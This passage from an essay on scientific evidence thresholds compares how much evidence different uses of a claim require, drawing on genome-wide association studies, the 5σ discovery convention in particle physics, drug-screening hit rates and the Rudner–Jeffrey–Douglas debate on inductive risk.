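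| Use the marker on patients | $10 million | $40 million | 80% | 3 |
| State the mechanism as fact in a textbook | 1 unit | 99 units | 99% | 4 |

For the assay, a list that is 86% false is good enough, because the laboratory discovers each false entry within days and loses only $200 on it. The marker's 72% chance of being true justifies paying for a trial but not using the marker on patients, since a false marker sends healthy people for scans and reassures sick ones. Djulbegovic and Hozo mention a case where doctors did not wait for trials. Tens of thousands of women with breast cancer received stem cell transplants on the basis of early studies, until randomised trials found no benefit and more harm.

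A claim needs the most evidence before it enters a textbook, because nobody has scheduled another test of it. Other researchers will design experiments around the claim, as microbiologists did around the mesosome for years. The four tests must also not share any bias. The figures for a textbook are the least reliable in the table. Djulbegovic and Hozo concede that benefits and harms are very hard to quantify outside medical treatment.

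### Missed discoveries

A false finding on a shortlist will fail its follow-up, whereas a true one that never reached the list may never get another look. In the example of repeated tests, three rounds with 80% power discard 49 of the 100 true features. Making the threshold stricter discards more. For the same sample of patients, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 cuts the power from 80% to about 31%. If a true finding is worth $20,000 and the follow-up always gives the right answer, the results are:

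| Threshold | True on the list | False on the list | Share that are true | Net value, $200 follow-up | Net value, $10,000 follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 495 | 14% | $1.49 million | −$4.15 million |
| 0.001 | 31 | 10 | 76% | $0.61 million | $0.21 million |

When follow-up is cheap, the strict list is worth less than half as much as the lenient one, although it looks far more respectable. If follow-up were expensive, the laboratory could not afford to test everything on the lenient list. *Impact of redefining statistical significance on P-hacking and false positive rates* describes the same tradeoff in models of journal publishing, where reducing false positives also reduces the number of true breakthroughs published.

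### Thresholds in genetics and physics

Geneticists who search the whole genome for common variants linked to a disease usually require a p-value below 5 in 100 million. *Exploring the potential benefits of stratified false discovery rates for region-based testing* explains this threshold as 0.05 divided by about a million independent tests. Geneticists became this strict because earlier findings often failed to replicate. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of earlier claims about genes and common diseases, in which only 6 of the 166 associations studied three or more times replicated consistently.

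In 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium arrived at a slightly looser threshold from the odds formula. According to Bayarri and colleagues, it assumed prior odds of 1:100,000 and 50% power, and wanted final odds of 10:1. The threshold is then

α = (1/100,000) × 0.5/10 = 5 in 10 million.

It reported 21 associations, and virtually all of them have since replicated.

Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, simulated a return to the looser threshold of 5 in 10 million. Of the additional findings, 18% were false with samples of about 20,000 people and 8% with more than 120,000. They recommend the strict threshold when each follow-up is expensive, such as breeding an animal model, and consider the looser one viable when a few more false leads do little harm, as in a computer analysis of groups of genes.

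Particle physicists ask for an effect of five standard deviations (5σ) before claiming a discovery. Background noise alone has about a 1 in 3.5 million probability of producing an effect that large. Lyons (2013) notes in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* that journals are very reluctant to print the word "discovery" for anything less. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* traces the convention to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld. Physicists then looked for new particles as bumps in graphs, and Rosenfeld estimated that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone would produce several 4σ bumps every year, but a 5σ bump only about every 35 years. A colleague's computer program hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred simulated ones that contained no particle. The experimenter picked out two simulated graphs as significant and dismissed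 the rest, including his own.

Apparent signs of a particle can disappear as more data come in. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) gives the example of two experiments at CERN, ATLAS and CMS, which saw signs of a particle at the same mass, at 3.9σ and 3.4σ, that later went away. Measurement bias is another reason for caution. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) points out that if physicists have underestimated such errors by half, a 4σ effect is really a 2σ effect.

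*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) objects that a "one-size-fits-all" discovery level ignores how extraordinary each claim is. The review of the look-elsewhere effect proposes three levels, applied after correction for the size of the search: 3σ to flag an anomaly for a targeted study on fresh data, 3.5σ to confirm a process that accepted theory predicts, and 5σ to announce something new. Physicists already accept 95% confidence for ruling a particle out, because if they are wrong, somebody will find the particle later.

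### Hit rates in drug screening

Drug researchers tolerate far more errors. The hit rate is the share of tested compounds that prove active, which corresponds to the PPV when a computer chose the compounds. Ivanov (2026), in *An efficient computational chemistry approach to generating negative data for drug discovery*, reports that most large laboratory screens have hit rates well below 1%. In one, 51 of 284,220 compounds were active. If the assay wrongly flagged even 1% of the inactive compounds, it would give about 2,800 false hits, so chemists have to retest the hits.

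A list that is mostly wrong can still be a great success. *Exploring Chemical Spaces in the Billion Range* describes a comparison on a single collection of compounds, in which computer selection had a hit rate of 12.9% and laboratory screening 0.55%. About seven of every eight compounds the computer selected failed, but its hit rate was still 23 times as high. Ivanov suspects that screens without any hits mostly go unreported, so published hit rates probably make the methods look somewhat better than they are.

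Scientists could use a network's features to choose compounds or genes to test, or to claim the discovery of a new mechanism. For choosing what to test, the features need only do better than the alternatives at an affordable cost. A claim to have discovered a mechanism is the kind for which geneticists and physicists set their strict thresholds.

### Inductive risk

All of these standards depend on both the evidence and the consequences of error, and philosophers disagree about whether scientists should weigh the two together. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that they can't avoid it. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

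Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, and should instead report how probable each one is and leave decisions to the people who face the consequences. He argued that a single hypothesis has many uses and no one verdict could suit them all. The invented marker supports him, because a 72% probability is high enough for one decision about it and too low for another. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 72% has thereby accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 72%.

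Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to choices scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. In the radiograph example, the radiologist has to decide whether a faint smudge counts as a shadow. She will mark shadows that are not there if she is lenient and miss real ones if she is strict. Her choice affects the final probability, and a reader who sees only that number cannot correct for it.

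Jeffrey's reply is hard to apply when reporting a network feature, because the researcher has to give the probability that the claim is true of the world. That probability is different from the p-value, the accuracy of the feature's name and the network's AUROC. To calculate it, she needs the number of features she screened, the power of her tests, the chance that one bias affected every test, and an estimate of how often similar features have held up, which is hard to get while failures go unpublished.

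The probability can therefore often be given only as a range. If the prior is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50, two independent tests of the kind described above leave a probability between 20% and 84%. She can also report the strength of the evidence separately from the prior, here as a factor of 256, so that a sceptical reader can apply it to different prior odds. She should state choices such as the radiologist's instructions, and ideally show how a stricter reading of the images would change the result.

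With that information, Jeffrey's division of labour works reasonably well for the assay and the trial, where someone else pays and can weigh the costs. It works less well for the choices Douglas describes, because the researcher has to make those herself before she has a probability to report. Others can still check her probabilities against the outcomes. If she gave 40 features a 70% chance each, about 28 should survive later tests.
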